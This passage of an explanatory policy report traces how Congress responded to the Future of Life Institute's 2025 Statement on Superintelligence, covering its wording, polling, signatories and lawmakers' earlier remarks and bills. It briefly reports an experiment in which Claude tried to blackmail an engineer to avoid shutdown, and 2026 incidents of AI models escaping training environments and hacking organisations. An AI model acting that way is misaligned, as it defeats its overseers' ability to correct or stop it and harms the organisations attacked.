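# How Congress received the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

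## What did the Statement ask for, and how can Congress respond to an open letter?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The one-sentence open letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Its signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Congress could write such a ban into US law, and in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to do so. The public record only partly shows whether the Statement influenced his bill or any other legislator's position.

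The Statement on Superintelligence calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, not lifted before" two conditions are met. Scientists must broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and the public must give its "strong" support, or "buy-in". Its preamble defines superintelligence and lists worries ranging from economic obsolescence to human extinction. The preamble also gives FLI's purpose, which is to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Making sure that these opponents know about one another, and that everyone else knows about them too, is a more modest aim than passing a law.

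The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014 and has more than 35 full-time staff in the US and Europe, according to the launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026). FLI describes its work as policy advocacy, public communication and grants, so it had ways of reaching legislators besides an open letter.

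### What the sentence leaves open

Both conditions must be met before the ban could end, so it would still cover a system trusted only by scientists or only by the public. Read strictly, "not lifted before" sets the earliest point at which the ban could end but doesn't require anyone to end it then. The natural reading, which most readers will adopt, is that the ban ends once the conditions are met.

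Signatories disagree even about whether the word "ban" applies. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says in the press release that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. FLI's own newsletter announced that people had signed "to Ban" superintelligence. Two members of Congress who hold the same view could give a reporter opposite answers about a ban if one had read Russell's comment and the other had read the newsletter.

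The definition also varies, from "essentially all cognitive tasks" in the Statement's preamble to "most cognitive tasks" in the press release. A system that beat every human at three-quarters of such tasks and failed at the rest would meet the press release's definition but not the preamble's. That inconsistency is acceptable in a petition but would not be in a criminal statute.

A legislator would have to fill in details missing from the Statement. FLI named no government to impose the prohibition, no law to establish it and no agency to enforce it. It also didn't specify who would judge scientific consensus. A regulator, a scientific academy, an international panel or Congress could do so by its own process, and they would probably reach different verdicts. Because a ban has to take effect before superintelligence exists, someone must also decide which present-day work counts as "development"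 of it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks superintelligence is likely to kill everyone if companies build it with current methods, tried to fill the gaps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites the Statement and describes how such a prohibition could work. It proposes a coalition led by the US and China and run by an executive council. The coalition would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and would approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster of more than 16 top-end AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. The agreement would also make some kinds of AI research illegal.

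Those limits are strict. By the paper's figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was already public, took about four times the permitted maximum to train. Scher and colleagues propose an international agreement because they estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. That estimate also weakens the case for Congress acting alone. They concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Other people who signed the Statement may want something much milder, which its wording allows.

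### Measuring "public buy-in"

The poll FLI released alongside the Statement comes closest to testing the second condition. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. In FLI's summary, 64% wanted companies either to hold off on superhuman AI until there was proof that people could control it safely, or never to build it. The summary also reports that 73% supported robust regulation and 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development.

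The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) lists a result of 64% for two separate questions. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* reported the 64% who wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI, while FLI's press release gives the 64% who want no superintelligence without scientific agreement that it is safe.

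The press release omits that the 64% on superhuman AI includes 30% who said nobody should ever develop it. That leaves about 34% for the Statement's actual position, which is to wait until it is safe. FLI writes of "scientific agreement" in describing this answer, whereas Bryson Gillette summarises it as development "only after confirming it can be controlled and made safe", with no mention of scientists. A search found no public copy of the questionnaire, so it is unclear which description is closer to the wording respondents saw.

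FLI's president, Max Tegmark, went further, saying in the press release that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That figure seems to count everyone except the 5%. If so, it includes people who were unsure and some of the 16% whom the pollster classed as "bought in" because they were content for superhuman AI to go ahead through normal business processes or faster.

Support for a ban also depends on the alternatives offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, found that they preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban. A member of Congress could in good faith cite this poll to support measures short of a ban, or the other poll to support a ban.

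### How it differs from the 2023 letters

The Future of Life Institute had made a far more specific request in an earlier open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and if the labs did not agree to it quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". The letter also called for policy measures including dedicated regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power and liability for harm caused by AI.

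Unlike the 2023 letter, the 2025 Statement has no addressee, technical threshold, time limit or fallback. It asks for much more, a ban with no end date instead of a six-month pause, but is much vaguer about how to get it. It was probably left vague so that more people could sign, including those who would have disagreed over the six-month limit or the GPT-4 threshold. The 2023 letter's precision had not achieved much anyway. When the Statement was launched, Axios recalled that the labs had largely ignored the earlier call to pause.

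The closer model is the *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. Like the 2025 Statement, it is a single sentence with a preamble that refers to creating "common knowledge". Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. They did not call for any particular action, so the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could all sign it and continue building AI. Signing the 2025 Statement would have meant asking governments to forbid the development of superintelligence, which several of those companies say they are trying to build.

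### Counting the signatures

Launch-day counts of signatories varied by outlet. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700, Axios more than 800, and Storyboard18's *Over 850 global leaders urge ban on 'AI Superintelligence'* (2025), drawing on CNBC, more than 850. These were presumably the people the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had recruited beforehand. By that evening FLI was posting a figure of more than 15,000, which must include members of the public. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported over 50,000. FLI's October newsletter is headlined *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, but the figure in its text is "almost 65,000".

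After that, growth nearly stopped, at least on the Statement's own site. In July 2026 its counter stood at 71,390, about 6,400 more than the figure in the October newsletter. The total included 5,000 signatures from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists 134,015 signatures for the Statement on its page of open letters, almost twice the July figure. Signatures added after July could explain the gap, as could a different rule about whose names to include. FLI explains on the page how it checks signatures (email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review) but not why the figures differ. *FLI Open Letters* gives 31,810 signatures for the 2023 pause letter, so the Statement drew at least twice as many on any count. None of these totals shows how many signatories are American voters, which is the number a congressional office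 would want.

FLI's dates are unreliable too. The October newsletter and same-day news stories show that the Statement was released on 22 October 2025, but the list dates it 22 September. The press release is now dated 27 March 2026, although it begins with the word "Today" and describes the launch. A reader who relied on that date would wrongly think that a senator's remark from January 2026 came before the Statement.

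### What counts as a response from Congress

Congress does not have to reply to an open letter. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, but the Supreme Court held in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) that it does not require policymakers to listen or respond. Congress has no equivalent of the British Parliament's petitions site, where petitions with 10,000 signatures get a written response from the government.

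It was not clear that the Statement was addressed to Congress. CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now* described the letter as "squarely aimed at tech giants" such as Google, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2025), in Fortune's *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI labs*, read it the same way. Legislators who said nothing had not turned down a request, so their silence is poor evidence of opposition.

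When members do respond, they can commit themselves to very different degrees. From weakest to strongest:

1. A public comment. The member mentions the Statement, or superintelligence, in an interview, a speech or a post. This costs almost nothing and can go either way, since mockery is also a comment.
2. A hearing question. The member spends committee time putting the matter to a witness, whose answer goes into the official record. It shows interest, though members ask hostile questions as well as friendly ones.
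3. Endorsement of the concern. The member agrees that superintelligence could be gravely dangerous, without backing a ban. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, did something close to this in 2023 when he signed the Statement on AI Risk.
4. Endorsement of the prohibition. The member says that development should stop, either by signing the Statement or in his or her own words. A non-binding resolution would belong here, because it has no legal force.
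5. A bill. The member introduces or cosponsors legislation that would prohibit superintelligence. Somebody now has to supply what FLI left out: a legal definition, an enforcing agency, penalties and some rule about when, if ever, the ban ends.

Some cases are hard to place on this scale. A bill that requires safety tests for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) is serious legislative work, but it counts as evidence of concern because it does not prohibit superintelligence. An aide's remark to a reporter counts as the member's stated position only if the member adopts it. The top of the scale is less demanding than it sounds, because any member can introduce a bill and most bills never reach a vote.

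A strong response may also have little to do with the Statement. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes Sanders calling for a "permanent BAN", which is tougher than anything FLI's signatories asked for and drops both of their conditions, scientific consensus and public buy-in. Plenty of people had warned about superintelligence before October 2025, so a member who only repeats the warning could have picked it up anywhere. A member who names the Statement, or who asks for both conditions together, is much more likely to have read it. Even then, showing that the member had changed their mind would require an earlier position on record to compare.

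## Who signed, and why might those names matter on Capitol Hill?

FLI put ten names at the top of the Statement's web page, and half of them come from American politics: Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Susan Rice, Admiral Mike Mullen and Joe Crowley, a former Democratic congressman. The others are three computer scientists (Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell) and two businessmen (Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also signed, lists all ten in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Prince Harry, who got many of the headlines, isn't among them.

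Almost any member of Congress could find a signatory whom they or their voters trust, but it is less clear that such trust leads to support for a ban.

### What each group of names offered

Bannon hosts *War Room*, a podcast for Donald Trump's most committed supporters, and Beck has a national radio show. Both reach people who vote in Republican primaries, the elections that matter for members in safe Republican seats. FLI recruited them with this in mind. CBS News described their presence as an attempt to appeal to Trump's Make America Great Again movement while his White House was trying to reduce limits on AI. Some of that audience did hear about the Statement through Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, which covered it on its website within days.

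In *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*, Dastin of Reuters took Bannon's signature as a sign of "potentially growing AI unease among the populist right", at a time when people with Silicon Valley ties held influential jobs in the administration. "Potentially" is the right word, because Bannon had been uneasy for years and is therefore a poor gauge of whether unease was growing. His podcast already had a "transhumanism editor", Joe Allen, who warned listeners about attempts to merge people with machines. The signature does show that Bannon was willing to put his name beside Susan Rice's on this subject. In May 2026 he joined more than 60 Trump allies in urging the president to test and approve powerful models before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

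The evangelical signatories are probably better evidence of a shift, or at least of a willingness to disagree with political allies. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* notes that Johnnie Moore was one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers. Walter Kim is president of the National Association of Evangelicals, which represents about 40 denominations. Transformer, whose publisher takes money from FLI, treated the Statement as further evidence of strong concern on the religious right. A few clergymen's signatures can't establish that, since leaders sometimes hold views their congregations have never considered. But a Republican office that would ignore a computer scientist might well return Moore's call. Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Pope on AI, could have a similar effect on Catholics, who make up more than a quarter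 of Congress.

Moore and Kim gave different reasons. Moore called superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary" as well as dangerous. Kim objected to a race "without clear and morally informed parameters". That objection doesn't rule out building superintelligence once someone has set those parameters.

Among the former security officials, Mullen has the most useful background. He chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, so neither party can easily dismiss him as partisan. Rice served Obama and later ran domestic policy for Joe Biden. Her name would reassure Democrats, but many Republicans have disliked her since the dispute over the 2012 attack in Benghazi. Jon Wolfsthal, a nuclear arms control specialist, worked for Obama's National Security Council. FLI's press release gives his old job title without the word "former", so a hurried reader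 in October 2025 might have thought he worked in the Trump administration.

Wolfsthal reasons like an arms controller. Hardin quotes him as saying that a technology smarter and faster than humanity, and just as lethal, "must not be unleashed" until its developers and funders know it cannot escape human control. His position is narrower than the Statement's. "Unleashed" suggests release, whereas the Statement would prohibit development. Wolfsthal would also apparently let developers and funders judge whether the technology can be controlled, and he doesn't mention the scientific consensus that the Statement requires.

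Mark Beall, a former director of AI strategy and policy at the Defense Department, warned of "power without moral restraint". Some members already knew of him because he had told a House committee in June 2025 that the US was in two AI races with China. The Center for AI Safety also lists him as a signatory of its 2023 statement on extinction risk.

The scientists gave authority to the claim that superintelligence is dangerous. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, and Hinton won a Nobel Prize in physics in 2024. Bengio and Russell had both testified to a Senate subcommittee in 2023. The press release counted five Nobel laureates, and the Future of Life Institute's October newsletter counted eight. The release lists Beatrice Fihn as a laureate, but the 2017 Peace Prize went to the anti-nuclear campaign she led.

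The newsletter also names Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who works in Beijing. Supporters of an international agreement could cite him as evidence that some Chinese scientists share the worry. Members of Congress who see AI mainly as a contest with China could just as easily view a signature from Beijing with suspicion.

Other signatories were angrier about technology companies than about extinction. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt asked whether AI needed to "groom our kids" and make "zillions of dollars serving ads". These complaints about products already on sale would appeal to members of both parties who work on children's online safety, but someone could share them all without having an opinion about superintelligence.

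The biggest disagreement among the signatories is over whether the ban should ever end. Bengio spoke of what must happen "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he can at least imagine reaching it. The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari agreed with Moore that it was unnecessary. All of them could sign a text with conditions attached. If a congressional office had asked them to help draft a bill, Bengio's answers would point to a ban that ends when set conditions are met, and Moore's to a permanent one.

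FLI's release quotes Prince Harry twice but includes no comment from Bannon, Beck, Mullen, Rice or Crowley, the signatories whose names had the most obvious value in Washington. A Senate aide could not have learned from it why Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, favoured the ban. Bannon and Beck did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment.

### Former members, but apparently no sitting ones

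FLI's newsletter counts seven former members of Congress "from both sides of the aisle" among the signatories but names none of them. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* also mentions former congressmen of both parties without naming them. One of the seven is Crowley, who represented parts of Queens and the Bronx from 1999 to 2019. He chaired the House Democratic Caucus, which made him one of the most senior Democrats in the House, before Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez beat him in a 2018 primary. No record was found that identifies the other six or their parties, but at least one must be a Republican if FLI's description is right.

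Unlike other signatories, former members know how a congressional office decides things and have friends still serving. The House also lets them onto its floor, provided they aren't registered lobbyists or otherwise seeking to influence a bill. But no record was found of Crowley or any of the others using those connections on behalf of the Statement.

FLI doesn't claim that any sitting member of Congress signed. It had good reason to advertise one, so the fact that its newsletter mentions none is fairly good evidence that none had signed by the end of October 2025. Mowshowitz lists Don Beyer, a serving Democratic representative from Virginia, under the heading "comments by signers", but this is probably a mistake. Beyer's comment doesn't say that he signed, and it refers to the danger raised by "these leading thinkers", which suggests he was describing other people's letter.

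CBS News reported that several British and European parliamentarians signed the statement. No members of Congress did, but a general rule against signing such statements can't explain their absence, because Representative Ted Lieu signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023. More likely, the 2023 statement was safer to sign because it called for no particular action.

The heads of the leading American AI companies are missing too. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told CBS News that he had written to the chief executives of all the major US developers and hadn't expected them to sign. Gizmodo noted that FLI's site for the Statement quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, Elon Musk and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, none of whom had signed. Quoting opponents' past warnings is fair in a debate, but a hasty reader could mistake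 the quotations for endorsements.

According to the newsletter, some people inside the industry did sign, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It also mentions two executives, Emad Mostaque, who founded the image-generation company Stability AI, and Peng Zhang, whose company it doesn't name. He may be Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu. If so, the head of one important AI company signed, but his support wouldn't help much in Congress.

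### Do unlikely coalitions persuade legislators?

The Center for AI Safety described the signatories as the broadest group yet to back a letter on AI safety. Campaigners like breadth because it might inform legislators, who face thousands of bills, cannot study most of them, and so rely on shortcuts such as who else is in favour. They learn little more from the support of ten similar organisations than from the support of one. When habitual opponents agree, a member can infer that the idea isn't a trick by the other side and that their own side is less likely to punish them for backing it.

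Randall Calvert worked out part of this logic in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), a formal model of political advice. He showed that a decision-maker can learn more from a biased adviser than from a neutral one, because a recommendation against the adviser's bias is so informative. Suppose, for example, that a senator thinks a proposed rule is equally likely to be good or bad. If an adviser who hates regulation would endorse 30% of good rules and 2% of bad ones, his endorsement raises the chance that the rule is good from 50% to about 94%. If an adviser who loves regulation would endorse 95% of good rules and 70% of bad ones, his endorsement raises it only to about 58%.

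The most informative signatories are the least expected ones. Moore is one, given his ties to Trump, and Mullen may be another, since retired admirals seldom campaign for limits on a technology with military uses. Bannon's signature is surprising more because of who signed alongside him than because of the opinion he endorsed. Hinton's and Bengio's were easier to predict, since both had been giving similar warnings since 2023.

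Geoffrey Lorenz's *Prioritized Interests* (2020) examines why congressional committees take up some bills and leave most to die. Lorenz used records of which interest groups supported which bills from 2005 to 2014, and measured how varied those groups' interests were. Bills with more diverse backers were more likely to get committee consideration. The number of groups and their campaign contributions did not show the same relationship. On the face of it, this is encouraging for FLI, because it suggests that the variety of signatories matters more than their number.

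Wiebke Marie Junk's *When Diversity Works* (2019) compares how often diverse and uniform lobbying coalitions got what they wanted on 50 policy issues in five European countries. Diverse coalitions did better on issues that attracted a lot of public attention, but coalitions of similar groups did better on obscure ones. Her explanation is that politicians care more about broad support when the public is watching, while varied partners find it harder to cooperate when it isn't.

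If her finding carries over to Washington, the Statement's broad list of signatories would have mattered little while few members of Congress were interested in superintelligence. The same list could matter more later if voters began asking about the subject.

Neither study is a close match. Lorenz and Junk examined organised groups lobbying on identifiable policies. The Statement came from individuals, most of whom did nothing together except sign it, and there was no bill for a committee to take up at the launch. Both studies are also observational, and diverse groups may gather around proposals that already look likely to succeed rather than improve their chances.

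The way FLI recruited signatories weakens the signal further. It approached people and published the names of those who agreed. No record was found of how many conservatives, generals or pastors it asked, or how many declined. If it asked three prominent broadcasters and two signed, that would be much stronger evidence of support among broadcasters than if it asked 300 and two signed.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which FLI supported the following March, looks much more like the coalitions that political scientists study. More than 40 organisations endorsed it, among them the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Unlike a list of famous individuals, unions and churches have members in congressional districts and staff who visit congressional offices.

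### How much is a signature worth?

Most of the signatories hold no office, control no votes in Congress and risked little by signing, so their signatures are weak evidence of how strongly they feel. Prince Harry, for example, risked almost nothing. An OpenAI or Anthropic researcher who signed needed some nerve to call for a ban on something their employer wanted to build, but the public heard much less about them.

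The statement's wording made it easier for everyone to sign. According to Mowshowitz, Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House until that August, objected that any practical version of the ban "would not feel nice to sign". Ball argued that enforcement would need some sort of global authority, which many signatories would recoil from. Tegmark replied that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

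Tegmark's argument is stronger as a defence of open letters, since campaigns often begin with a principle. But Ball's objection matters more for judging how solid the coalition was. Bannon and Rice agreed on a sentence of about 30 words. Nothing on the record shows that they would agree on an enforcement agency, let alone a treaty with China.

Research on how members of Congress take cues gives another reason for caution about how much names on a website influence them. John Kingdon interviewed House members for *Congressmen's Voting Decisions* (1973) about how they had made up their minds on particular votes, and found that fellow members and constituents mattered most. As far as anyone can tell, no sitting members signed the Statement, and its signature totals don't show how many signers are a given member's constituents. In a field experiment, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) worked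 with a political group that sought meetings with 191 congressional offices. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the group revealed that the people attending were campaign donors, and not just constituents.

Much of the press coverage led with celebrities. Nolan's headline in Fortune began with Prince Harry, as did Gizmodo's and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Transformer opened with Meghan Markle, and AFP put "Celebrities" first. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) used pictures of Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Bannon. Reuters led instead with the right-wing broadcasters. None of these headlines mentioned Mullen, Rice or a former member of Congress. The celebrities got the Statement noticed, but a legislator who read only the headlines could reasonably have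 taken it for entertainment news.

A later congressional document is better evidence of which names mattered. In March 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a bill to halt data-centre construction, cited the Statement and attributed it to Hinton, Bengio "and other tech leaders". It did not name Bannon, Mullen or the evangelicals, none of whom are tech leaders. The drafters evidently wanted to show scientific support rather than the coalition's political range, at least in that document.

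Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, also responded to technical expertise, though he was responding to a different letter. In *STATEMENT: Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition* (2026), he backed an appeal from more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies and cited warnings "from the people building them". He wrote in August 2026, after AI models had escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations, so those incidents may have influenced him more than the names did. These are only two cases, both from 2026, but in each the congressional document invoked the authority of people who understood the technology.

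## What had members said about superintelligence before October 2025?

Before the Statement appeared on 22 October 2025, several members of Congress had said publicly that AI might escape human control, and two senators had defined superintelligence in a bill. A search found no sitting member who had called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

Many members talked about artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead. The term usually means AI that can match a person across most kinds of mental work, which is less capable than the superintelligence the Statement describes. Members rarely distinguished the two carefully, so a member who warned about AGI may not have had superintelligence in mind.

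### From the extinction letter to the first proposals

Ted Lieu has the clearest early record, because he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk in May 2023. A year later, Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reported that he was still concerned, but he had taken only narrow action. He and Sara Jacobs, another California Democrat, had worked on a provision in that year's defence bill that would require a human to take part in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. On AI that might help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, he said "we're still gathering data". Even as co-chair of the House task force on AI, he wasn't ready to propose general limits on the technology.

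Some senators were more ambitious. In 2023 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed requiring developers of advanced models to register with a federal agency, which would issue licences and could audit the models. In April 2024 Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of the largest models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. These threats mostly involve people using AI to cause harm, rather than an AI system acting against everyone's wishes, although Romney did complain to Roll Call that the US had no rules against actions with "existential" consequences.

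Neither plan got far. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, published a bipartisan road map for AI legislation in May 2024 after months of briefings. The road map and its supporting material mentioned existential risk only once. Romney expected no law that year because "we move as slow as molasses". He left the Senate in January 2025.

### The June 2025 hearing

The fullest discussion of superintelligence before the Statement came on 25 June 2025, at a hearing about China held by the House Select Committee on the CCP. According to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead* (2025), the chairman, John Moolenaar, opened by placing AI at the centre of a new Cold War. The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Mark Beall.

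Beall, the former Pentagon official, handles relations with Congress for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, according to the Federation of American Scientists. He told the committee that the US was in two races with China. One was for commercial, military and diplomatic advantage, which he thought America could win. The other was towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time" because people might lose control of very advanced systems. Members usually treated these two dangers as one. The danger from China is a reason for America to hurry, but building superintelligence first doesn't help much if nobody can control it.

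Beall's requests were mild for someone who would sign a call for prohibition four months later. He wanted tighter protection of American technology, faster military adoption of AI, and a classified programme to measure the risks of weaponisation and loss of control. If uncontrollable systems seemed close, he said, the US should consider "a narrow dialogue with China" about precautions. He also criticised both techno-optimists and doomers. He may have grown more worried between the hearing and the Statement, or he may have judged that a hearing on beating China was a bad place to ask for a ban. The second explanation is at least as likely, since he had already signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement.

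Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, brought a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He described AGI as AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities" and can act without human intervention, a definition that on its face includes superintelligence. He said that AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it is safe". He was working on a bill, the AGI Safety Act, that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people.

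Of the remarks found from before October 2025, Krishnamoorthi's comes closest to the Statement. He wanted proof of safety first, from both countries. But like Jon Wolfsthal, he spoke of release, not development, so a company could build a superintelligent system and use it privately without breaking his rule. He also didn't ask for public consent or say who would decide that a system was safe. "Aligned with human values" would be hard to put into a statute, because researchers have no agreed test for it. A search found no record that he had introduced the bill by the time the Statement came out, so there is no text to settle these points.

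Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, told Beall his testimony made clear that superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Beall had not used the word "existential" aloud, so Tokuda had probably read his written statement. She called AGI a precursor to that danger and asked whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with. Most of her colleagues worried about what China would do with AI, but Tokuda allowed that the US might cause the disaster itself. Her time ran out, and she asked for written answers. She mentioned "strong oversight and accountability" as a remedy, which is well short of a ban.

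Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, also talked about superintelligence, but unlike Tokuda he saw it as a prize rather than a threat. He compared the contest with China to the race against Nazi Germany for the atomic bomb and said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. He wanted the US to pursue AI dominance "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project". Beall had warned less than an hour and a half earlier that this was a different sort of race, but Torres didn't address this. Of the 16 members the transcript lists as present, only Torres and Tokuda said "superintelligence" or its abbreviation.

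Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked the most technical question. He understood that AI systems would soon do their own research and solve problems in ways "that we can't control", and he asked what red line China must not cross. Beall answered that the danger starts when an AGI-level system can build its own successors. Moran said he absolutely agreed, and added that the US had to win the race. It isn't clear what he had agreed to, because Beall's line would apply to any country, but Moran had asked only about China, and a minute earlier he had asked how the US could "best harness" the same capability. An op-ed that Moran reportedly published in October 2025 might settle this, but a search found no copy.

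Some observers thought the hearing marked a turning point. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said that members had shown an awareness of the subject "that would have been unthinkable just months ago". It cited Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, who said that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many" committee members and that anyone who felt no urgency wasn't paying attention. The transcript shows that much of his urgency was about losing to China, which makes him a weaker example. A few sentences after those remarks, he said "We have got to win" and asked about the risks of putting data centres abroad. He then asked two witnesses whether attention to safety might slow the United States down, though he was careful to say that safety mattered.

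Transformer's other examples hold up better:

- Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, raised an Anthropic experiment in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Clark told him not to worry, because companies research such behaviour and publish the results. Dunn replied that he wasn't sure he felt "a lot better".
- Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit what adversaries could do with AI "at the extremes". He also said that the US had to win the race.
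- Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk uses of AI needed mandatory checks by a third party. Clark thought it was too early, because nobody had yet agreed on the tests.

Transformer's writer admitted that this optimism about Congress might be wishful thinking. But the hearing shows that these members had heard the central argument for the Statement four months before FLI published it, sometimes with the same anecdotes. Krishnamoorthi displayed a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI. Beall brought up bunkers in his testimony, and Hardin quotes him doing so again in FLI's press release. If a member of this committee talked about uncontrollable AI in November 2025, they may not have got the idea from the Statement.

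### Warnings about work, and a committee at the Pentagon

Other members who sounded alarmed that summer were often worried about jobs. In June Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, published an essay accusing the leading companies of a "fraud" on the public. Perrigo (2025), in *TIME100 AI 2025*, quotes his charge that they were racing to deploy "job-killing AGI as quickly as possible". Murphy's office presented the essay as a warning about "existential risks", but the headline was about the destruction of the economy and culture. He seems to have meant the loss of livelihoods and a way of life rather than extinction. He wanted strong government intervention so that citizens, not companies, would manage the change.

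Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wanted the armed forces to plan for AGI. His bill of 31 July 2025, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), would have told the Secretary of Defense to set up a steering committee on AGI by 1 April 2026. One Democrat cosponsored it, according to the American Institute of Physics, which tracks science legislation. The bill is little evidence of whether Rounds thought anyone should build AGI, because someone could prepare for it while wanting it, fearing it or simply expecting it.

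Senator Hawley spoke at the National Conservatism Conference in early September. In excerpts published by his office (*ICYMI*, 2025), he said that transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits, "cannot coexist" with Americanism. He predicted that AI would put millions out of work and called for strict technical standards to protect children from chatbots. His objection to the AI industry's ambitions was more sweeping than any made at the June hearing, but the excerpts contain no call to ban superintelligence.

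### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Three weeks after that release, and 23 days before the Statement, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that did address superintelligence. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories that maintain nuclear weapons. Anyone developing a system trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations would have to take part in the tests. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban training above a hundredth of that amount.

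Developers would have to join the programme and give the Secretary of Energy any material requested for running the programme. The Secretary could ask for the system's code, its training data, details of its design and training, and its weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which largely determine how it behaves. Companies guard the weights closely because a rival or a foreign government that had them could run the model itself.

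A developer that refused could not legally deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The bill sets no maximum fine. "Deploy" covers selling a system, giving outsiders access to it, or publishing it for anyone to download.

The bill would penalise anyone who deployed a covered system without joining the programme and handing over the requested material, but it doesn't require the system to be found safe. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them. A company that had cooperated fully could still release the system, even if the report found serious risks. In this respect the bill is weaker than the licensing plan the same two senators put forward in 2023, under which an agency could presumably have refused a licence. It is also weaker than Krishnamoorthi's rule that AI should stay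 unreleased until "we know it is safe".

On superintelligence itself, the U.S. Senate text requires a system to have three features, or to be easy to modify so that it has them. It must be able to:

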